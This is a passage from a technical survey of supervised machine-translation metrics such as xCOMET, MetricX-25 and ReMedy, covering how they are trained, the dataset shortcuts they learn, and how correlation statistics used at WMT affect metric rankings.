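$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{labels}}$$

$L_{\text{score}}$ is the squared error of the score, and $L_{\text{labels}}$ measures how far the predicted labels are from those of human annotators. The developers trained the model in three stages with different values of λ. They first used about a million DA ratings with λ = 0, so the model learned only to score. They then used 176,000 MQM examples with λ = 0.983, which put nearly all the weight on finding errors. Finally, they used about 25,000 especially reliable MQM examples, each annotated by three people, with λ = 0.055.

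When a reference is available, xCOMET scores each translation three times, with the source, with the reference and with both. It also calculates a fourth score from its own error labels, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one from a starting total of 25. One minor and one major error leave 19 of the 25 points, or 0.76. The final score is a weighted average:

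$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{reference}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\hat{y}_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\hat{y}_{\text{errors}}$$

If the first three scores were 0.70, 0.82 and 0.80, the result would be 0.79.

Critical errors are rare in MQM data, so Guerreiro and colleagues created some for training by replacing translations with unrelated sentences or repeating a short phrase up to ten times. They then tested xCOMET on good translations into English to which a program had added errors. The larger model failed to detect any error in only 0.2% of the Chinese–English translations with a negation error and 2.9% of those with a changed number, the kinds of mistake that embedding similarity tends to miss. It missed 17% of the cases in which a language model had replaced some of the words with plausible alternatives. One of xCOMET's other training sets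 also consisted of deliberately damaged translations, so many of the test errors probably resembled errors it had seen in training.

### MetricX-25

Most of the metrics so far use models designed to represent text, but Google's MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, a language model that generates text. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) converted it into an encoder, which produces vectors instead of new words, then averaged the vectors and added a layer that outputs a score.

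The input specifies the two languages, and the country where that matters, because leaving a phrase untranslated can be acceptable for some pairs, such as two dialects of Arabic. It ends with a label for the type of score wanted, MQM or ESA, so that one model can predict both types used in the 2025 contest.

The developers train the metric in two stages, first on z-normalised DA scores and then on an equal mix of DA and MQM scores. For the second stage, they convert raw DA scores to the MQM scale and label them as ESA, because people use the DA and ESA scales in similar ways. Both stages also include a small share of synthetic bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

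Juraska and colleagues compared this recipe with simpler ones on data from 2024. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of translations on which the metric agreed with the human ratings.

| Training data | English–German, rated with MQM | Average of nine pairs, rated with ESA |
|---|---|---|
| DA only | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| DA and MQM mixed | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DA, then MQM | 55.4 | 55.0 |
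| DA, then DA and MQM mixed | 55.7 | 55.1 |

On English–German, the choice between DA and MQM for training changed the score by more than four points. The model was the same, so this difference comes from the ratings and from the languages and texts they cover. On the ESA pairs, all five recipes score within a point of each other. The team ran each recipe only once, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. Mixing in DA scores at the second stage helped more with ranking whole systems on the ESA pairs, raising agreement from 85.7% to 87.1%.

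### Learning from preferences

Raters who disagree about whether a translation deserves a score of 60 or 90 may still agree that it is better than another one. Some developers therefore train a metric on pairs of translations of the same source to score the better one higher. The metric is still supervised, because the preferences come from human ratings.

The first COMET paper included a metric of this kind, COMET-RANK. It moves the vector of the better translation (**h**⁺) closer to the source and the reference than the vector of the worse one (**h**⁻). For the reference, the loss is

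$$\max\{0,\ d(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h}^+) - d(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{h}^-) + \varepsilon\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two vectors. The loss falls to zero once the better translation is closer by at least ε. There is a matching term for the source. Out of English, COMET-RANK agreed with human judgments of single segments better than the first regression versions did in seven of eight language pairs.

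COMET-RANK was surprisingly worse than the regression versions at ranking whole systems. Rei and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. WMT kept a pair only if the two DA scores were at least 25 points apart, because with a smaller gap it is unclear which translation is better. COMET-RANK was therefore trained only on easy comparisons, but the best systems often differ by much less.

ReMedy, a newer metric, uses the method that developers use to train chat models on human preferences. It gives the better translation a score $r^+$ and the worse one a score $r^-$, and its loss is

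$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^- - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The margin *m* is the difference between the two human ratings, so a clear preference requires a wider gap between the scores than a slight one. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.37 without a margin and 0.55 with a margin of 0.5, and training with the margin would push the scores further apart.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, and nothing keeps the scores within a sensible range. In Tan and Monz's first version, they rose to an average of 17.2. Adding a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3 lowered the average to 1.3 and raised the metric's accuracy, averaged over systems and segments, from 65.9% to 72.9%.

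A version of ReMedy trained on XLM-RoBERTa-large was more accurate on WMT 2022 than a COMET regression model with the same base. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.8% for systems and from 54.5% to 55.4% for segments. This supports training on preferences, but some of the gain may come from ReMedy processing its texts together, whereas COMET processes them separately. Training on pairs also removes the effect of a rater's harshness only if the same person rated both translations.

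### What the ratings teach

BLEU counts both "Spanish" in place of "Italian" and "do not" in place of "don't" as mismatches, although a rater would object to the first and ignore the second. A supervised metric can learn how much each error matters from thousands of human ratings, without anyone writing rules for it.

There is some evidence that COMET's scores reflect specific translation errors. *The Inside Story* (2023) identifies the words in a translation that most affected COMET's score and compares them with the errors that annotators had marked. In Chinese–English and English–German examples, those words covered most of the marked errors, although COMET was trained only on overall scores. But a metric whose score depends on many words, including correct ones, could also cover most errors. In one example, COMET gave a translation a low score of 0.68, which was consistent with the words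 identified, but the experts disagreed with the score.

A made-up example illustrates how the same training can help in one domain and mislead in another. Suppose a metric measures only two properties, each from 0 to 1: the output's word overlap with the reference and its fluency. A developer fits it to ratings from one domain and obtains

$$\text{score} = 50 \times \text{overlap} + 40 \times \text{fluency}$$

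| Translation | Domain | Overlap | Fluency | Fitted score | Which people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 61 | P |
| Q | Training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 42 | |
| X | New | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60 | |
| Y | New | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53 | Y |

In the training domain, people prefer P to Q. The fitted score matches this preference, but overlap alone does not. In the new domain, people prefer Y, a clumsy but accurate translation, to X, a fluent mistranslation. The fitted score ranks X first, while overlap alone matches the human preference.

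Weights of 60 for overlap and 30 for fluency would have ranked both pairs correctly, giving P 57 and Q 45, and Y 60 and X 54. So would any weights where the one for overlap was between 1.6 and 6 times the one for fluency. The developer missed them because nothing in the training ratings suggested relying less on fluency, perhaps because fluent translations in that domain were nearly always accurate as well. The developer could use ratings from the new domain to correct the weights, which isn't possible with a metric that only counts overlap, because it has none.

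*Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) combines the scores of existing metrics, using weights fitted to WMT's human ratings from 2021 to 2024. It sorts source sentences into two to seven groups by meaning, so that the weights can depend on the kind of sentence. This could help if fluency matters more in some kinds of text than in others and the rated data include enough of each kind.

### Habits of the rated corpus

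The ratings also contain regularities that have little to do with the quality of any one translation. In WMT's data up to 2023, the average human DA score, rescaled to 0–1, was 0.51 for German–Czech and 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali. Such gaps partly reflect how good the participating systems were. A metric can lower its training error just by learning the typical score for each language pair. Researchers look for such shortcuts by training "sentinel metrics" on ratings while withholding information needed for a proper judgment.

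In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether COMET learns typical scores from its training ratings. They retrained it several times, each time removing the highest or lowest quarter of the ratings for one language pair, and then scored the same translations with every version.

| Ratings used for training | Average score, English–German | Average score, English–Chinese |
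|---|---|---|
| All | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Without the worst quarter of English–German | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Without the best quarter of English–German | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Without the worst quarter of English–Chinese | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Without the best quarter of English–Chinese | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The translations were identical, so the changes in their scores came entirely from the training data. Removing ratings for one language pair sometimes also changed the other's scores. If all the scores for a language pair rise by the same amount, the ranking of systems within that pair stays the same. But COMET scores of 0.79 in one pair and 0.77 in another are weak evidence that the first pair's translations are better.

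This can be a problem when developers use a metric to select data. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) reports COMETKiwi scores for a large collection of sentence pairs that its developers gathered to train a translation model. Sentence pairs in languages with little data scored noticeably lower, especially when the other language was Chinese. Good sentence pairs may be rarer in those languages, but the developers suspect that COMETKiwi may also give some language pairs lower scores regardless of quality. If it does, using a single cut-off for all languages would discard good sentence pairs in the languages that have the least data.

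Trained metrics can also misjudge kinds of output that are missing from their ratings. BLEU gives an empty translation the 0 it deserves, but COMET gave empty translations an average of 0.34 for English–German and 0.39 for English–Chinese, probably because its training data contained none. The reference-free version of COMET scored eight of 550 German–English translations from a real system lower than an empty line. COMET also gave 0.81 to Russian text where the target language was Ukrainian, compared with 0.83 for the correct Ukrainian translations. Zouhar and colleagues recommend adding a hand-written rule that sets the score to 0 whenever the output is empty or in the wrong language.

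Rating protocols also change. The WMT entry *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) still used COMETKiwi and xCOMET as baselines, although the 2026 ratings came from the new contrastive version of ESA. The entry prompts GPT-5.4 for a score and treats a translation as error-free if the score is above a threshold. Garland and Berger had only older ESA ratings to help them choose the prompt and threshold, and they could not know whether raters would be stricter under the new protocol. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, rather than one that gave the best result at one exact threshold.

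## What correlation with human judgments measures

Researchers can measure how closely a metric follows human ratings in several ways, and the choice can change which metric ranks first. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists four versions of Kendall's tau that WMT used between 2010 and 2022. On some measures, a metric can score higher by predicting which sentences are hard to translate, which it can do without using the translation.

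### Scores and ranks

Suppose a rater gives four translations of one sentence 90, 70, 70 and 40 points, and a metric gives them 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20. Pearson's r measures how close these pairs of scores lie to a straight line. For metric scores $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$ and human scores $y_i$ with average $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\ \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

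Here r is 0.97. The metric and the human judges can use different scales, but for r to equal 1, the gaps between translations must be in the same proportions on both. r falls short of 1 mainly because the metric scores the two middle translations too close to the best one.

Kendall's tau ignores the size of the gaps and looks only at order. It takes every pair of translations and counts the pairs that the metric and the rater put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). The version called tau-b also counts the pairs that only the human scores tie ($T_h$) and those that only the metric ties ($T_m$):

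$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

The four translations form six pairs. The rater and the metric order the translations the same way in five of them. In the sixth, the rater scored both translations 70, while the metric scored them 0.80 and 0.75. Tau-b is therefore 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

Tau-b leaves out pairs that are tied in both the human and the metric scores, so two metrics can get almost the same score even when one makes many more mistakes. In an example from Deutsch's team, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives the same scores but swaps the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong, and its tau-b is 0.78. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which wrongly splits six ties, and its tau-b is 0.77.

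They proposed a pairwise accuracy that counts a correctly predicted tie ($T_{hm}$) as an agreement:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

This gives the two metrics 0.93 and 0.60. For the four translations it gives 5/6, or 0.83. But a metric like COMET almost never produces two identical scores, so it would be marked wrong on nearly every pair that humans scored as tied. Tie calibration therefore treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε, chosen to maximise the metric's accuracy on the test data. With a threshold of 0.1, the scores 0.80 and 0.75 count as a tie, and the metric agrees with the human judgments on all six pairs.

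Ties matter because they are common in MQM data. In the English–German ratings from WMT 2022, 53% of the pairs were tied, and in three quarters of those pairs neither translation had an error. COMET-22 gave equal scores to 1.3% of the pairs, and GEMBA, using GPT-4, gave equal scores to 69.6%.

Tau-b also has a weakness that a developer could exploit. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of Metric-X, a forerunner of MetricX-25, into a few equal bands. Metric-X's average correlation rose sharply because the translations that were hardest to tell apart now had equal scores and were left out.

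### Whole systems

At the system level, exact ties are rare, and pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order. It counts a pair of nearly equal systems the same as a pair with an obvious winner, although the human ordering of the nearly equal pair may be due to chance.

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT adopted in 2024, takes account of this uncertainty. For each pair of systems, a program repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen sentences and records how often the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. That share is a p-value. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if they are about equal. With one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, SPA averages over all pairs of *N* systems:

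$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|\right)$$

If the p-values from the human judgments and the metric are 0.45 and 0.55, the two rank the systems in opposite orders, so pairwise accuracy gives 0, but SPA gives 0.90 because both rate the systems as nearly equal. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.45, pairwise accuracy gives 1 and SPA gives 0.57. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call SPA a heuristic because a p-value measures neither the size of a quality difference nor the probability that one system is better.

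WMT used Pearson's r to evaluate metrics at the system level for many years, but one very bad system can inflate it. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) attributes this observation to Mathur and colleagues (2020). Suppose people give four good systems 80, 79, 78 and 77, and a metric gives them 0.82, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.85. The metric's order is almost backwards, so r is −0.80. Adding a fifth system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 0.40 raises r to 0.99, while pairwise accuracy rises only from 1/6 to 1/2. Almost any metric gives a terrible system a low score, so outliers make weak metrics look nearly as good as strong ones.

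### Pooling translations of different sources

Segment-level tests also require a choice of which translations to compare. A researcher can compute a separate correlation for each source sentence, using all the systems' translations of it, and average the results. Another option is to pool every translation of every source in a single calculation, as WMT did in 2021 and 2023. A third is to compute one correlation per system, which also mixes translations of different sources.

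Suppose three systems each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. People score the translations of the easy sentence 95, 90 and 85, and those of the hard sentence 50, 45 and 40. The table shows three imaginary metrics.

| What the metric does | Scores, easy source | Scores, hard source | Pooled r | r on differences within sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects only which source is hard | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.98 | 0 |
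| Detects this, but ranks the translations backwards | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.94 | −1 |
| Ranks the translations correctly, but misses the difference in difficulty | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.18 | 1 |

Pooling ranks last the only metric that can be used to choose between translations. Pooling is still useful for evaluating metrics meant to catch bad translations before publication, because that task requires scores that mean the same thing for every source. The last metric in the table would fail at that task.

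The final column shows the pairwise difference Pearson (PDP), from DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. For each source *s*, it takes the difference between every two translations *i* and *j*, and then pools these differences:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{i,j}(x_{si}-x_{sj})(y_{si}-y_{sj})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s}\sum_{i,j}(x_{si}-x_{sj})^2\ \sum_{s}\sum_{i,j}(y_{si}-y_{sj})^2}}$$

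If every source has the same number of translations, this is the same as subtracting each source's average from its scores and computing r on what remains. With a single source it is Pearson's r, so the first example again gets 0.97.

Averaging a separate r for each source gives all sources equal weight. A source whose twenty translations are perfect except for one trivial error then counts as much as one whose translations range from perfect to useless. PDP gives large differences more weight, but a single extreme score can distort it, as with any Pearson correlation.

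### Sentinel metrics

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much a metric can raise its pooled correlation by recognising hard sources. They trained XLM-RoBERTa-large on WMT's DA and MQM ratings, much as COMET's developers had, but withheld part of the input. One of these sentinel metrics receives only the source, one only the reference, and one only the translation. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so it cannot rank them.

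They added the sentinels to the WMT 2023 results for Chinese–English and ranked the metrics, grouping those too close to separate statistically. When they computed correlations over all translations pooled together, the source-only sentinel came in the fourth group, ahead of GEMBA-MQM in the seventh, COMET in the ninth and BLEURT in the tenth. When they computed correlations within each source, the sentinel fell to the last group and GEMBA-MQM rose to the first.

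Long or complicated sentences tend to get worse translations from every system, so a metric trained on ratings can lower its error by learning to recognise such sentences. Some leading metrics may have done this. Across the pooled translations, the scores of xCOMET-Ensemble, the 2023 contest version of xCOMET, correlated at 0.750 with those of the source-only sentinel and at 0.650 with the human ratings. For MetricX-23, the correlations were 0.690 and 0.625. Part of this similarity to the sentinel must come from shared training data, and part is legitimate, since hard sources do get worse translations.

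xCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored translations of more than 400 characters above 0.9, even though human raters judged many of them perfect or nearly perfect. Training on squared error probably encourages this, because it favours an average score when the metric can't detect whether a long translation contains a mistake.

DiIanni and Deutsch tested the sentinels on English–German data from WMT 2024, where each statistic gives a different picture.

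| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Pooled r | Average r by source | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | Yes | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.322 |
| GEMBA-ESA | No | 0.282 | 0.361 | 0.507 | 0.319 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.201 | 0.229 | 0.435 | 0.241 |
| BLEU | No | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
| Sentinel, translation only | Yes | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
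| Sentinel, source only | Yes | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

The source-only sentinel scores every pair as a tie, so its accuracy of 0.429 means people judged 42.9% of the pairs to be ties. BLEU's accuracy was only 0.002 higher. On English–Spanish, where 68% of pairs were ties, the best metric had an accuracy of 0.689.

The sentinel that is given only the translation is harder to identify as a poor metric. It can detect clumsy grammar but not a wrong meaning, yet it had higher tie-calibrated accuracy than COMET-22. Under PDP it ranks below BERTScore, which seems more sensible. On English–Spanish, however, the sentinel scored 0.229 under PDP, about the same as COMET-22 at 0.227. DiIanni and Deutsch consider that result less reliable because so many of the translations had perfect scores.

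### Small errors and small gaps

Tie-calibrated accuracy scores the translation-only sentinel so highly because it counts each pair the same, however far apart the two items are. DiIanni and Deutsch showed this by building imaginary metrics from the human annotations that each detect one type of error perfectly and ignore all others.

The 2024 English–German data contained 1,884 punctuation errors, most of them worth only 0.1 points. A metric that detected all of these and nothing else would have a PDP of only 0.038, but its accuracy would be 0.526, well above COMET-22's 0.482. The data also contained 39 passages too garbled to annotate, worth 25 points each. A metric that detected only these would have a PDP of 0.459, but its accuracy would be 0.431, barely above that of calling everything a tie. Across all error types, accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors (rank correlation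 0.66) than with their average severity (0.30), while PDP correlated more strongly with severity (0.74) than with number (0.40).

Tie calibration also favours metrics with continuous scores. GEMBA-MQM adds up whole errors, so many of its scores are identical, and no threshold can separate them. Perrella and colleagues added random noise to its scores, enough to break ties but too little to reverse any order. The noise adds no information about quality, yet it raised the metric's accuracy on test sets with few human ties. When there were no human ties, the noisy version ranked second among the metrics they compared and the original ranked second to last. Choosing the threshold on separate data doesn't fix the problem, because continuous metrics then gain or lose depending on how closely the share of ties in that data matches the share in the test set.

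### Changing the raters

The ranking of metrics also depends on whose ratings count as correct. Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's 2020 ratings with expert MQM ratings and recalculated how well that year's submitted metrics ranked the systems. The original raters were crowd workers for Chinese–English and a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. Each figure below is a system-level Kendall's tau, averaged over a group of metrics.

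| | English–German, original ratings | English–German, MQM | Chinese–English, original ratings | Chinese–English, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Overlap and edit metrics such as BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| All metrics, with human translations among the systems | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

On Chinese–English, overlap metrics agreed with the crowd's ratings much better than the average metric did, but agreed with the experts' ratings less well than average. The crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference instead of the source, so they may have preferred translations that resembled the reference, which also get higher BLEU scores. The test covered fewer than ten systems in each language pair, and the Chinese–English correlations could be due to chance.

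The last row shows a much larger change. The experts rated human translations clearly above all the machine translations, but most metrics did not. Agreement measured on machine translations alone did not show this failure. The original raters had placed one English–German human translation, a deliberate paraphrase of an existing reference, last of ten. The experts placed it third, behind only the other two human translations.

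### The limit set by disagreement

Ratings contain random error, so even a metric that measured the true quality of every translation exactly could not match them perfectly. In the 2020 data, two groups of professional translators, one marking errors and the other giving scores from 0 to 6, ranked the systems in nearly the same order. On single segments, Kendall's tau between the groups was only about 0.5.

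Errors in human ratings limit how highly a metric can correlate with them. In a simple model, each rating is the true quality plus a random error, and the errors of two independent teams have the same typical size. The correlation between the teams' ratings then equals the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality. The highest expected correlation between a metric and either team's ratings is the square root of that share.

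On the English–German data from WMT 2023, a second team's human ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.656 with the official ratings, which puts the limit for a metric at about 0.81. xCOMET-Ensemble reached 0.695. Its higher correlation does not show that it measures translation quality better than the second team did, because a metric can correlate more closely with the official ratings just because its scores lack that team's random errors.

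DiIanni and Deutsch assume that people should outrank metrics. They therefore count it in PDP's favour that the two extra rounds of human ratings came first and second by PDP on this dataset, but fifth and eighth by tie-calibrated accuracy. This check is reasonable, but anyone who chooses PDP for this reason cannot then use it to prove that people outrank metrics. On Chinese–English, xCOMET-Ensemble came first by PDP as well.

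### Bias against variance

A metric can be better than human raters at identifying the better of two systems when the budget is small. Suppose system A is truly one point better than system B on the 100-point DA scale, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 independent ratings of each system, B would get the higher average rating 39% of the time, falling to about 8% with 2,500 ratings of each.

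A metric can score thousands of outputs, so its average hardly varies. Suppose system A is better than system B. If the metric understates the gap as 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3, it ranks B above A only 2% of the time. But if its bias makes B look half a point better, it ranks B above A about 95% of the time, and adding test sentences would make it wrong more often.

Wei and Jia measured this trade-off on 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019. By resampling the data, they estimated that BERTScore disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs, and that bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this. BLEU disagreed on 14.1%. Even a metric that ranked every pair correctly would have disagreed on 4.7%, because the human ranking was uncertain.

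They concluded that BERTScore was about as accurate as a human study with 600 ratings per system. Detecting a difference of one point would take at least 10,000 ratings from an annotator who made no random errors, and the five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were less than three points apart. But the comparison treats crowd ratings as unbiased. If crowd workers share a preference for literal translations, BERTScore's true error could be larger or smaller than estimated.

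von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, calculated how many ratings it takes to separate two systems if a metric labels each output as adequate or inadequate. If the labels are right 70% of the time for both kinds of output, a real gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 4, because the metric mislabels some of each system's outputs. With 10,000 such labels, the smallest gap they could reliably detect was 3.5 points. With 5,000 human ratings it was 1.9 points, and combining 2,500 human ratings with 10,000 automatic labels gave almost the same result. Their basic formula assumes that the metric makes mistakes at the same rate on every system, so it leaves out favouritism towards one of them.

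Gao and colleagues found that such bias can make a metric's results look far more certain than they are. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems from GEMBA's scores alone, and only about 30% of these contained the difference found by human raters. To correct for this, they estimate the difference from the metric's scores on many outputs, then adjust that estimate using human ratings of a small sample.

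When unrated outputs greatly outnumber rated ones, this saves a share of the human ratings roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and metric score differences. A correlation of 0.5 would save about 25% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 only about 9%. Metrics with quite different correlations can therefore both be of limited use to anyone paying for ratings.

### Which choices favour supervised metrics

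Pooling generally helps supervised metrics because they can learn from past ratings which sources are hard. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the supervised MetricX-23 had a pooled r of 0.625, compared with 0.449 for the unsupervised GEMBA-MQM. When DiIanni and Deutsch averaged r by source, MetricX-23 scored lower, at 0.373 to GEMBA-MQM's 0.434. On PDP it scored slightly higher, at 0.428 to 0.408. On English–German, MetricX-23 scored higher on every measure.

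Some unsupervised metrics also benefit from pooling. On English–German, Prism with a reference ranked tenth of 34 by pooled r (0.516) but 31st by PDP (0.121). Its reference-free version scored 0.425 by pooled r and −0.139 by PDP. Some sentences are probably more predictable than others however well a system translates them, so a metric based on likelihood can reflect the difficulty of the source without being trained on ratings.

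Tie calibration puts metrics that count errors at a disadvantage. These include prompted models, such as GEMBA-MQM, and the supervised metric MaTESe, which predicts error spans. BERTScore and COMET, which have continuous scores, both benefit from tie calibration. Outlier systems make weak metrics look better than they are, whether supervised or unsupervised, and in practice the weak metric is often BLEU.

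Supervised metrics benefit more directly when they are tested on the same kind of ratings they were trained on, as MetricX-25's results after training on DA and MQM ratings showed.

Comparing only translations of the same source removes the advantage from pooling, and supervised metrics still mostly lead. On the 2024 English–German data, xCOMET had a PDP of 0.443, compared with 0.319 for GEMBA-ESA, the best unsupervised metric. On Japanese–Chinese, GEMBA-ESA had a PDP of 0.356, slightly ahead of xCOMET at 0.346 but behind the supervised MetricX-24 at 0.400.

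## Translation shared tasks up to 2024: the case for training on ratings

In WMT's contests from 2022 to 2024, the leading metrics had been trained on human ratings. These results are the main evidence that training on ratings improves agreement with human judgments, though the 2025 contest reversed some of the rankings. The evidence is also weaker because the trained metrics had usually learned from earlier editions of the same contest.

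### BLEURT on the 2017 to 2019 ratings

Sellam and colleagues compared BLEURT with BERTScore and BLEU on translations into English from three years of the contest. For each year, they trained BLEURT only on ratings from earlier years, 5,360 of them for 2017 and 147,691 for 2019. The table shows Kendall's tau on single segments, averaged over seven language pairs.

| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
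|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | No | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore with BERT-large | No | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.300 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | No | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without synthetic errors | Yes | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

BLEURT and the first version of BERTScore both use BERT-large, so the gap between them can't be due to the pre-trained model. Even without its training stage on synthetic errors, BLEURT was ahead by 0.065 in 2017 and 0.032 in 2019. But switching BERTScore to RoBERTa, a later model trained on more text, raised its 2017 result by 0.047, nearly as much as BLEURT gained from training on several thousand ratings.

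Training on ratings was not enough on its own. RUSE, one of the best entries of 2018, was trained on the same ratings but used older sentence embeddings. Its average was 0.286, below both versions of BERTScore.

BLEURT's lead also depended on which statistic was used. On WMT's official measure for 2019, a variant of Kendall's tau, BLEURT and BERTScore with RoBERTa both averaged 0.336. BLEURT had about 28 times as many ratings to train on in 2019 as in 2017, yet its lead had shrunk, probably partly because the 2018 and 2019 ratings were noisier.

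### The 2022 contest

In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) ranked 20 metrics on English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. The texts came from news, social media, online shopping and conversations, about 500 sentences from each. Professional translators or trained raters marked translation errors under MQM. The organisers ranked the metrics in 201 ways, varying the language pair, domain, level and statistic, and took a weighted average of the ranks.

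| Metric | Fitted to ratings? | Average rank | System pairs in the right order | Segment tau, English–German | Segment tau, English–Russian | Segment tau, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | Yes | 1.20 | 85.0% | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 1.32 | 83.9% | 0.368 | 0.400 | 0.428 |
| BLEURT-20 | Yes | 1.91 | 84.7% | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| YiSi-1 | No | 3.27 | 79.2% | 0.235 | 0.227 | 0.296 |
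| BERTScore | No | 3.88 | 77.4% | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.316 |
| chrF | No | 4.70 | 73.4% | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| BLEU | No | 5.31 | 70.8% | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.145 |

MetricX XXL ordered about 6% more of the system pairs correctly than YiSi-1, the best unsupervised metric in the ranking, and about 14% more than BLEU. On single segments, its lead over YiSi-1 was between 0.12 and 0.20. The segment figures come from pooling translations of different sources, so they may overstate the advantage.

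Training on ratings did not guarantee a good result. HWTSC-Teacher-Sim, a reference-free entry that the organisers list as supervised, ranked behind chrF. SEScore did well without any ratings. Its developers automatically damaged ordinary sentences, gave each a penalty based on the severity of the damage, and trained a model to predict the penalty. On Chinese–English segments, SEScore reached 0.331, compared with 0.332 for the 2020 version of COMET, but on English–German it reached only 0.266, compared with COMET's 0.319.

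On two other sets of human ratings, MetricX XXL did better than unsupervised metrics in one and worse in the other. In the first, mostly professional raters scored translations in 13 language pairs by comparing them with the source. MetricX XXL agreed with them on 86.2% of system pairs, YiSi-1 on 78.5% and BLEU on 70.7%. In the second, crowd workers compared translations into English with a reference. chrF and BERTScore each agreed with them on 66.6% of system pairs, and MetricX XXL on 62.0%.

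The organisers advised against using the crowd ratings. Quality checks had removed 63% of them, and no metric's segment-level correlation with the remaining ratings reached 0.1 in any language pair. The advice seems right, but it means the case for trained metrics depends on their agreement with experts.

### How the organisers tested robustness

The organisers also concluded that trained metrics are robust across domains. Earlier training and test data had come mostly from news, so they ranked the metrics separately in each of the four domains. Neural metrics ranked above overlap metrics in all four.

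This is weaker support for training on ratings than it seems. BERTScore and YiSi-1 are also neural metrics but are not trained on ratings, so the neural metrics' lead over BLEU and chrF in every domain can't be credited specifically to that training. Ranks can also hide losses, because a metric could lose half its lead outside news and still come first. In English–Russian, a different annotator rated each domain, so differences between domains could be due to the raters.

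The other evidence came from challenge sets, which pair correct translations with deliberately incorrect ones. A good metric should score the correct translation higher. Four teams contributed sets, and the organisers concluded that trained metrics did better on them than overlap or embedding metrics.

Individual results were more mixed. On a set of more than 19,000 items from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the best metrics for German–English were YiSi-1, BERTScore and COMET-22. For English–German, the best metrics were all trained. A team from Huawei found that some metrics generalised poorly because they were sensitive to the style of the text.

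### The 2023 and 2024 contests

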